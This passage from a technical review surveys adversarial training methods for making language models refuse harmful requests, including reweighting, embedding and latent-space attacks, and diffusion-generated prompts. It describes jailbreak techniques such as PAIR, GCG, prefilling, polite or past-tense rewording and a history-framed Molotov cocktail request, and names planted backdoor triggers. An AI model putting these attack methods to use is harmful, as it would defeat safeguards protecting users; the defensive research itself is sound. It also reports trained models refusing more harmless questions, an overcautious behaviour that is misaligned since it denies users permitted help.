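| Average loss, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

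With the usual settings, every model classified at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group correctly. The models failed only on new examples, so group DRO had almost no training loss to reduce. It still helped on Waterbirds, but hardly at all on the other two datasets.

Sagawa and colleagues responded by preventing the models from fitting every example, either by stopping training early or by greatly strengthening the penalty on large model weights, in one case from 0.0001 to 1. A model that can't fit every example will fit some poorly, and the training objective determines which. Average-loss training fit the rare group poorly, so stronger regularisation lowered its worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Group DRO protected the rare group, and with early stopping its average accuracy was only one to three points lower than that of average-loss training.

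Group DRO's changing weights also did better than the simpler remedy of sampling every group equally often. With the best settings for each method, accuracy on the worst group was 91.4% for group DRO and 88.0% for equal sampling in Waterbirds, 88.9% and 83.3% in CelebA, and 77.7% and 64.8% in MultiNLI.

A model can fit a small group's training examples well and still generalise badly to new examples from that group, so the team tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. A group of five examples would get an extra $0.45C$, compared with $0.01C$ for a group of 5,000, so training gives more weight to small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

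These results may not carry over easily to a developer with five requests. The smallest group had 56 examples. In the comparison with equal sampling, the team also used separate validation data from every group to decide when to stop training, and five requests leave little to set aside for validation. The stronger weight penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt mild regularisation. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that many reweighting methods end up with nearly the same model as average-loss training (ERM). The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than examples, trained with a squared-error loss. Every update adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one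 model reachable by such updates fits all the examples exactly. Changing the importance of the examples changes the individual updates, but training still converges to that model.

The team demonstrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 model weights. The proof extends to very wide neural networks. Regularisation makes a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. The result assumes that training continues until the loss goes to zero and that each example's weight settles at a value above zero.

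Adversarial training partly avoids this problem because it keeps producing new variants, so the losses are less likely to vanish. WARDEN therefore has something to reweight even when a model refuses every original request. Its results fit this explanation. WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded after CAPO, and it had no room to improve Llama-2-7B, where CAPO had already stopped every attack.

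Reweighting can also fail to change which classifier is best, even if the model still makes mistakes. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, consider classifiers judged only by their error rate. Every mistake then counts equally, so the worst-case distribution shifts weight from correct answers to mistakes. Within a KL ball of radius 0.1, the worst case raises an error rate of 10% to about 26%, and an error rate of 20% to about 40%. Unless the worst-case rate reaches 100%, the classifier with the fewest errors on the observed data also has the fewest in the worst case.

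Training uses a smoother loss, so reweighting can still change the model. But Hu, Niu and colleagues show that, for a model with a single output score, reweighting has the same effect as ordinary training with a loss that rises more steeply for bad mistakes. This may not reduce the number of errors under a new distribution, and it makes the model more sensitive to unusual examples. It is more useful to make the adversary reweight whole groups, so that it cannot pick out individual mistakes.

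### When the hardest example has the wrong label

Like training on the worst variant, KL weighting can concentrate on a mislabelled example. Suppose we add the harmless question about recognising a fake bank email, which is wrongly labelled for refusal and has a loss of 3.9, to the three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. At a temperature of 1, the mislabelled example gets 83% of the weight, and the real failure, with a loss of 2.0, gets 12%. At a temperature of 0.5, the mislabelled example gets 98%.

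*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how wrong labels affect distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which gives more weight to high-loss examples. The paper used a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It first removed the 1,000 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, then flipped 20% of the remaining labels. Training on the average loss became only slightly less accurate, but two forms of DRO lost much more accuracy and became unstable. The paper's remedy, also called DORO, discards the small share of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest.

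On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy on the worst group was 64.6% with average-loss training. A form of DRO that trains on the worst share of examples scored 63.9%, and adding DORO raised this to 68.0%, though the uncertainty ranges for those two scores overlap. The evidence is stronger on CelebA, where DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%. For both datasets, the team chose the final model using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels.

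Wrong labels also hurt performance in the text experiment with weighted variants. For example, replacing "She" with "He" in "She is my daughter" makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so the original label becomes wrong. The average development score was 83.5 without augmentation, 78.1 when every variant kept its original label, and 84.5 when a second model supplied the labels. The label comparison covered only weighted training, so it doesn't show how much of the drop to 78.1 came from the weights.

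Researchers are still looking for a method that handles both outliers and distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes that such a method should at least reduce to standard DRO when the data contain no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-resistant training when the distribution does not shift.

Discarding high-loss examples is risky when the developer is looking for rare failures. With the four examples above, dropping the highest loss removes the mislabelled question. If that question weren't in the set, the same rule would remove the example with a loss of 2.0, which is the one the model most needs to learn from. Loss alone can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a hard one, so somebody has to read the examples. Reweighting makes this easier because it often puts most of the weight on a few variants, which a reviewer can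 check first.

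## Do attacks inside the model prepare it for unseen prompts?

WARDEN reweights variants that other methods find by shifting vectors inside a language model. No user can type such a shift, so these methods are useful only if a model that learns to refuse under shifted vectors also refuses prompts that people can write, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

### Why search among vectors?

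The gradient shows how to change a token's embedding to make a harmful answer more likely, but the resulting embedding almost never matches another token's. A search through text therefore has to propose new tokens and run the model to test each one. GCG does this to optimise a string appended to the request. R2D2 runs GCG during training, with five search steps per example and 512 candidate strings per step.

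In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report that R2D2, which trains against attacks found with GCG, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each example. Their own search takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings and needs 20 passes. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with GCG and 3.2 seconds with the embedding search, although R2D2's batches were also four times as large. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also moves from text to embeddings because searching text takes so much computation, whether the search is for strings of tokens or for whole rewritten prompts.

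In the embedding search, the perturbation set contains every version of the request in which each token's embedding moves by at most ε. For Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the average length of an embedding. A region that small probably contains no other token's embedding, so nearly all the variants in the set are sequences of vectors that no prompt could produce. The set also leaves out the variants a developer most wants to cover, such as past-tense and translated versions of the fraud request. Changing the tense adds and replaces whole tokens, and translation replaces nearly all of them.

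Some protection could still carry over to such rewrites, because the model uses the same weights on ordinary text. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the in-context learning paper gives a theoretical explanation of why embedding perturbations help against jailbreaks written in text. Experiments are needed to measure how far the protection extends.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues propose two training methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). Both need a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The search looks for the shift δ that makes that particular harmful answer most likely:

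$$\delta=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\;\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Searching for a shift that produces a harmful answer differs slightly from the worst-case objective used so far, which would look for the shift that makes the refusal least likely. A model can fail to refuse by producing nonsense, and aiming for a harmful answer avoids wasting effort on such failures.

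CAT then lowers the following loss, where r is a harmless request from the retain set and a is its helpful answer:

$$-\tfrac12\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log P_\theta(a\mid r)$$

The first term pulls the model towards the refusal, the second pushes it away from the harmful answer, and the third keeps it helpful. The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the logarithm by 3.9, and cutting it again to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, even though the model was already unlikely to give that answer. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch the term off once it has fallen far enough, and use seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

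CAPO avoids the problem by setting a target. It compares the model under attack with the original model $\theta_0$ on the unaltered request:

$$h=\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the original model finds the refusal 100 times as likely as the harmful answer, CAPO aims for a ratio of about 740 under attack, because e² is about 7.4. Going past the target raises the loss again, which is why CAPO can do without a retain set. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the square. This must be a slip, since it would drive h away from the target.)

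The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and three attacks on the text. Two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, were also used in the WARDEN experiments. In the third, PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers it. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
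| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

Training against attacks on the model's internal vectors also protected it against text attacks, but unevenly. CAT sharply reduced GCG's success on every model, but did nothing against PAIR on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to cover new wordings, because PAIR is the attack most like a person rewording a request. CAPO stopped PAIR on Phi-3-mini, so the gap may depend on the loss as well as the perturbation set.

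The gain came from the attack itself, not just the extra refusal training. Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no shift lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. Training with a shift made by a single large gradient step lowered it by 62.5 points.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give with only four models, so I would not rely on it. On Zephyr-7B, GCG succeeded 5% of the time in the original tests, but Zhang and colleagues later measured 15% on the published CAT model and 22.5% when they retrained it.

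Polite wording exposed another weakness. Most training requests were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the models learned to react to that form. R2D2 refused to tell a story when commanded to, but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. On polite versions of the HarmBench requests, training with CAT lowered attack success from 42.5% to 15% for Mistral, but training with CAPO raised it from 5% to 10% for Gemma, a difference of two requests. Still, the embedding attacks did not reliably prepare the models for even this mild rewording.

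### Moving the attack deeper

An embedding represents a token before the model has processed the meaning of the sentence. Latent adversarial training instead shifts the hidden states at a later layer, where two differently worded requests for the same thing may already have similar representations. If so, a small shift there could correspond to a large change in wording.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part f, which turns the input into hidden states, and a second part g, which turns these into an output:

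$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This attack is untargeted, meaning it is designed only to raise the loss on the correct output. Many of the shifted hidden states again match no possible input. The team sees this as an advantage, because a freer search may find failures that a search over inputs would miss. To keep the search out of meaningless regions, they clip each value to the range seen in the current batch.

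Their experiments tested failures that were absent from training. They first planted trojans, also called backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Then they trained the model on clean data, which never included the triggers, under one of three kinds of perturbation: an attack on the input or embeddings, an attack on the hidden states, or a random shift of the hidden states with the same length as the attack.

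On ImageNet, attacking the hidden states during training gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, both for the planted triggers and for 18 unfamiliar types of attack. Training against small pixel changes often left the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before. The advantage of attacking the hidden states was much smaller on text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it improved the overall trade-off by only about 1% more than attacking the embeddings. In Llama 2, it removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks did on one dataset and worse on another. Some runs made the trojans harder to remove, regardless of the type of perturbation.

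The team also chose which layer to attack based on clean and robust performance, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They ran no jailbreak tests, so the paper supports the general idea much better than it supports any claim about chatbots.

### Aiming at the harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined hidden-state attacks with the targeted search that CAT uses. The attack minimises

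$$-\log P\big(\hat y\mid f(x)+\delta\big)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

so it makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely at once. The model update minimises the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a loss on harmless data without any attack. The search shifts only the positions of the prompt, because the search and the model update use different answers. It worked best when it perturbed several layers, each with its own limit.

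The away term here is −log(1 − P(ŷ)), which approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so it cannot decrease without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this form in CAT and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both groups found their methods sensitive to settings.

The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B. The third row combines attacks on the embeddings with attacks on four hidden layers.

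| Training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilled answer | GCG | Many examples plus GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusals only | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusals under attack | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |

In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. None of these attacks was used in training. Plain refusal training apparently made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, while training under attack made it less vulnerable but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 2.5 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of hidden-state attacks and embedding attacks, because the team always used both together on Llama 3. An untargeted version did about as well against most attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG, so knowing what the harmful answer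 looks like helped against those two.

The team could still jailbreak this model by hand. In their example, a user says he has been studying twentieth-century history, asks about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asks how to make them. This resembles the past-tense attack and the question about fraudulent emails of the 2010s that defeated the developer who had five examples.

The backdoor results are more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger phrase, and trained them to prefer harmless answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The training did not use the trigger. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Three of the triggers gave these results:

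| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | DPO with latent attacks, prompt without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary DPO barely changed the response to one of these triggers. The latent attacks helped with all three, though the ILoveAppleJuice trigger clearly still had some effect. These models had a specific fault that the search could find inside the model without knowing the trigger phrase. A new form of a harm may be a less well-defined target, since it need not come from a single hidden mechanism.

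### Many shifts instead of one

CAT and targeted latent training always search for attacks that produce a written harmful answer, which usually begins by complying directly. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful answers as role-play, code or text in another language. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeting such a narrow range of answers limits the protection, and propose a search that needs no harmful answer.

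Their method looks for K directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each a vector of length one. It adds one direction, multiplied by a strength μ, to the hidden state of every token at layer 10, and measures how far the hidden states move at layer 20. Averaging this movement over N harmful requests gives

$$c_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h_{20}(x_i\text{ with }\mu v_k\text{ added})-h_{20}(x_i)\Big]$$

The average is large only if the direction moves all the requests in roughly the same way, because opposite movements cancel. The search then adjusts the K directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C whose columns are $c_1,\dots,c_K$. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which describe how far its columns spread along perpendicular directions. It never exceeds the sum of the columns' lengths, and reaches that sum only when the columns are all perpendicular.

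Two directions are enough to show how this works.

| The two average movements | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| Length 1 each, same direction | 1.41 |
| Length 1 each, 60 degrees apart | 1.93 |
| Length 1 each, perpendicular | 2.00 |
| Length 2 each, same direction | 2.83 |

The objective rewards movements for being different and for being strong, and the last row shows that strength can outweigh difference. The objective has no term for harm. The method relies on the model refusing these requests at the start, so a large change in its behaviour is likely to be a change away from refusal.

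Each round has ten search steps followed by twenty training steps. The training teaches the model to refuse the harmful requests under every direction, and to answer harmless ones as the original model did while the shift is present. It averages the loss over the directions, whereas the worst-case objective uses only the direction with the highest loss.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on seven kinds of jailbreak that they had not used in training. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored how much each answer helped with the harmful request, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average over the seven attacks and the score for CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task. The table also includes Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training, which generates new prompts.

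| Model | Attacks | Original | Targeted latent training | Distributional training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | All seven | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | All seven | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | All seven | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
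| Mistral 7B | CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

The CodeChameleon results are the most interesting because earlier methods gave little protection against that attack. Some of the learned directions made the model answer in code, although the search was not designed to look for code, so the training may have prepared the model for this form of harm without an example of it. On Llama 3, nearly three quarters of the improvement over distributional training came from this attack. On FewShot, an attack in which another language model writes test prompts from a few examples, target-free training was slightly worse than both alternatives.

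On Qwen and Mistral, the highest remaining scores, about 11, came from TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, as in PAIR. Protection is again weakest against rewording. The models also became more cautious. Llama 3 refused 20% of borderline harmless questions, up from 10%, though targeted latent training raised this to 38%.

The training set held 1,000 harmful requests, so the results are about new forms of attack and provide little evidence about learning from five examples. The search needs only a few requests at a time. It drew eight, and did worse with two or 32. A developer with five requests could therefore run the search, but the model would see the same five in every round and might learn to refuse only those.

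### Is diversity what matters?

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of diversity by training four versions of Qwen: one with no shifts, one with a single targeted shift, one with 512 directions, and one with the 64 most dissimilar of those directions. The 64 directions gave about the same robustness as all 512, and both did much better than the single shift. They call this causal evidence that coverage of different behaviours, rather than the number of directions, improves robustness.

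The experiment shows that 448 of the directions were unnecessary. It doesn't show that the other 64 worked because they were dissimilar, since no version used 64 similar directions or 64 picked at random. When the team varied K in another experiment, robustness improved greatly up to 64 directions and barely after that, so 64 directions may be enough whether or not they are dissimilar. The comparison with the single shift is also confounded, because it both changes the number of directions and removes the written target.

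Other results in the paper suggest that diversity alone achieves little. A search with 64 directions starts from random perpendicular ones, and in one traced run these produced more varied movements at layer 20 than the optimised directions ever did. By the paper's measure of spread, they were equivalent to about 55 fully independent directions, compared with 42 at the end of the search. But only 17% of the random directions' outputs were harmful, compared with 67% after optimisation. Raising the strength μ above 15 on Qwen also made the outputs more varied but less harmful, and the trained model became slightly less robust and refused more harmless questions.

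A useful set of shifts therefore has to cause several kinds of real failure. Repeated searches for one worst point could in principle find several kinds too, because each update repairs the failure just found, so the next search has to find another. This works badly if every search aims at the same written answer. It also takes many rounds if the model has dozens of separate weaknesses, and a new repair can undo an old one. Searching for K directions at once is a more direct way to find different failures, but it needs roughly K times as much memory during the search.

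Even 64 directions are few compared with the ways people can word a request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed vector moves the model's current states only along straight lines, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated paths.

### Random and worst-case shifts in unlearning

Unlearning has the same problem with unseen prompts. A model may fail on the exact text it was trained to forget but still give the information when someone asks for it in another way.

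Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to several unlearning methods. The attack shifts the hidden states to bring the forgotten text back, and the model is trained to forget it anyway. When they made Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, adding the attacks lowered the model's score for remaining familiarity with the books from 0.038 to 0.012 on questions in Spanish, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included summaries of the books. The original model scored 0.68 and 0.58 on these tests, so ordinary unlearning accounted for most of the reduction.

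The gain was larger for hazardous biology, where the model was trained on documents and tested on multiple-choice questions. Zephyr-7B originally answered 62.5% correctly. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the knowledge came back easily, with scores rising to 63.0% and 55.4%, respectively, after up to 20 training steps on the same two forgotten documents.

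Random shifts take less compute than worst-case shifts because they need no search, but they usually work less well. As with noise added to images, most of a random shift has little effect on the loss. A hidden state in Llama 2 has 4,096 values, so to first order a random shift typically changes the loss by only about 1/64 as much as the worst shift of the same size. A developer could compensate with much larger random shifts, but these would also disturb everything else the model does. The experiments of Casper and colleagues, which compared random and worst-case shifts of the same length, mostly agree with this. The worst-case shifts usually removed trojans with less damage to ordinary performance, though the margin was small for text classification, where random shifts sometimes did as well.

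Adding random noise to a model's weights has a longer history in unlearning. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) explains that more noise makes the weights less dependent on the forgotten data, but also less dependent on the data the model should keep.

In their own study, Hsu and colleagues examine what unlearning leaves behind near the forgotten examples. The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without those examples. An unlearned image classifier may match this retrained model on a forgotten picture but differ from it on slightly altered copies. If the unlearned model still recognises an altered copy and the retrained one doesn't, they call this residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 0.03, they found it in more than 7% of the forgotten pictures. Checking only the original pictures would have missed these cases.

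They also argue that such disagreement is inevitable for inputs with many dimensions, but the proof is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, which is odd for models that are supposed to be nearly the same. The guaranteed probability of disagreement is also at most

$$\frac{2b}{1-e^{-a}}$$

where a and b measure how closely the unlearning procedure matches retraining. With a = 1 and b = 0.00001, this is about 0.003%. The measured 7% is much better evidence that the problem exists than the theorem is.

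The proposed remedy resembles worst-case augmentation with the goal reversed. It looks for altered copies that the unlearned model still classifies correctly, and trains the model to stop recognising them. A developer who has trained a chatbot to forget a fraud technique could use the same check, with rewordings as the altered copies.

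## Can new text be generated from a few examples?

Training on shifted embeddings protects models least against rewording. A developer can instead have a language model rewrite each known harmful example in the past tense, in another language or in the style of a known attack. Each variant is then a prompt that somebody could type. This helps only if the variants are still harmful requests and resemble those the trained model will receive.

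### Coverage error and search error

Hu and colleagues trace the failures of adversarial training to two errors. Coverage error arises when the training examples represent only a small part of the harmful requests people could make. Search error arises when the inner maximisation misses the worst variant near a training example. Together they make up the gap between the loss a developer sees in training and the loss that matters:

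$$R_{\text{all}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{all}}-R_{\text{known}})}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{known}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}$$

Here $R_{\text{found}}$ is the average loss on the variants the search found, $R_{\text{known}}$ is the average true worst-case loss around the known examples, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is the expected worst-case loss over all harmful requests. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6 for the developer with five fraud requests. A perfect search would raise $R_{\text{found}}$ to 0.5, but the remaining gap of 1.1 to $R_{\text{all}}$ comes from requests unlike the five.

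Embedding attacks cannot close that part of the gap, because a small shift never turns a request into its translation. Suppose every token's embedding has length 1 and the search may move each one by up to 0.05, the limit Xhonneux and colleagues used for Mistral. The embeddings of two unrelated tokens are roughly perpendicular, so they are about 1.41 apart, 28 times that limit. Even two similar tokens, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, are 0.63 apart. A shift also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so no shift of any size can turn a 12-token English request into a 17-token German one.

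### Writing prompts for a fixed harmful answer

Hu and colleagues propose Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which reduces coverage error with generated prompts and search error with embedding attacks. To generate the prompts, DAT starts from a harmful answer and works backwards to prompts that could have produced it. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it writes from left to right, with the prompt before the answer. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can hold the answer fixed and write the prompt.

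The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a harmful behaviour and an answer that begins to comply with it. The experiments used 100 behaviours from the HarmBench training set.
2. Fix the answer and have LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, write 1,000 prompts for it.
3. Give each prompt to the target model and have the StrongREJECT grader score how harmful the response is.
4. Keep the 16 prompts with the highest scores, which gives 1,600 prompts for the 100 behaviours.
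5. Train on these prompts with CAT, the embedding method from the previous section, while keeping the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

With G as the generator, ŷ as the harmful answer and y as the refusal, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda D$$

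where D measures how far the model's answers on the retain set have drifted.

The third step gives some protection against wrong labels. If LLaDA writes a harmless question, such as how to recognise a fake bank email, the target model should give a harmless answer, so the prompt scores low. But a harmful prompt that the model already refuses also scores low, so the filter also selects for prompts that the model fails to refuse.

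A developer with five fraud requests would get 80 prompts this way. The prompts could vary greatly in wording, but each would lead to one of the same five fake bank emails. To get a prompt for a forged invoice, the developer would need to supply a forged invoice as the answer.

### How well did it work?

Hu and colleagues tested on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 random scrambles of each prompt's spelling, and repeated requests, which sample 1,000 answers to the unaltered prompt. The inpainting attack tries prompts from a diffusion language model. The last column of the table shows how many harmless but suspicious-sounding questions from XSTest the model answered, and the other results are attack success rates.

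| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
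| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT's advantage comes mostly from the inpainting attack. That attack generates prompts by the same method that produced DAT's training data, so the result shows that the protection extends to new behaviours, but not that it extends to a new kind of prompt. On the other four attacks, DAT was no better than CAT overall on Llama. It did better than CAT on Qwen, though its embedding search there took 40 steps and CAT's took 20. The paper's motivating examples, past-tense rewording and translation, are not among the tests.

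A later test of the released models gave weaker results. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found that at least one attack succeeded on 44% of behaviours for Qwen and 47% for Llama, compared with 18% and 36% in the original results. Most of their measurements closely matched the originals, but their version of PAIR succeeded 35% and 38% of the time, instead of 0% and 8%. DAT's protection against rewording therefore seems to depend heavily on how good PAIR's attacking model and its instructions are. Chen and colleagues' comparison on seven other jailbreaks also suggests a modest benefit, with DAT's average scores only 0.3 to 1.8 points better than those of targeted latent training.

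MixAT, a 2025 method, combines changes to a prompt's text with shifts of its embeddings. PAIR succeeded against it only 3% of the time on Llama and 2% on Qwen, which suggests that changing the text during training helps against rewording. Inpainting still succeeded about three quarters of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because MixAT relies on attacks such as GCG, which exploit quirks of one model, while a diffusion model generates prompts that would naturally precede a harmful answer from any model. As evidence, they report that inpainting prompts generated to attack Llama also worked on five other models much more often than GCG prompts did. Their explanation fits the inpainting results but doesn't explain why MixAT works against PAIR.

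### New prompts or harder prompts?

DAT generates prompts, picks the ones on which the model fails, and searches for the worst embedding shift around each. Any of these steps could explain the improvement. One ablation on Llama dropped the embedding search and trained on the generated prompts alone. Inpainting then succeeded 23% of the time, but Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time, up from 0% with full DAT. CAT, which uses the search without the generated prompts, had the opposite weakness. At least one attack succeeded on 88% of behaviours with either the search or the generated prompts alone, and on 36% with both. This is good evidence that generation and local search fix different failures.

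Another ablation kept the search and changed which generated prompts went into training.

| Generated prompts used for each behaviour | Success of the inpainting attack |
|---|---|
| The 16 least effective of 1,000 | 61% |
| One highly effective prompt | 54% |
| The 16 most effective of 1,000 | 22% |

Sixteen weak prompts did slightly worse than one strong one, so generating a lot of new text is not enough. The rate for CAT without any generated prompts was 88%. On a rough reading, adding even weak prompts lowered it by 27 points, and choosing strong ones lowered it by another 39.

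That split probably overstates the value of choosing hard prompts. LLaDA's output varies in quality, so the 16 least effective prompts of 1,000 are likely to include nonsense and harmless questions. A developer who skipped the selection would train on a random 16, which the paper doesn't test. The settings also differ between experiments. With the same number of prompts, DAT's inpainting success rate is 32% in the main results and 22% in the ablation, where the model also answered somewhat fewer harmless questions.

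The selection also differs from the inner maximisation because DAT chooses its 16 prompts only once, by testing the model before training. As the model improves, some of these prompts stop being hard, and prompts that the filter discarded may become new weak points. Only the embedding search keeps adapting to the current model.

### Does the theorem guarantee better coverage?

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the remaining coverage error. Let $R_{\text{gen}}$ be the expected worst-case loss when the generator writes the prompts, and suppose that two conditions hold. The loss always lies between −M and M, and the generator's prompts for a harmful answer differ from real ones by a total variation distance of at most ε on average. Then

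$$|R_{\text{all}}-R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Total variation distance, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If 10% of real requests are in the past tense and the generator never uses the past tense, ε is at least 0.1. The average losses under the two distributions differ by at most 2Mε, because the distributions agree on all but a share ε of their probability, and in the worst case the loss on that share is M under one distribution and −M under the other.

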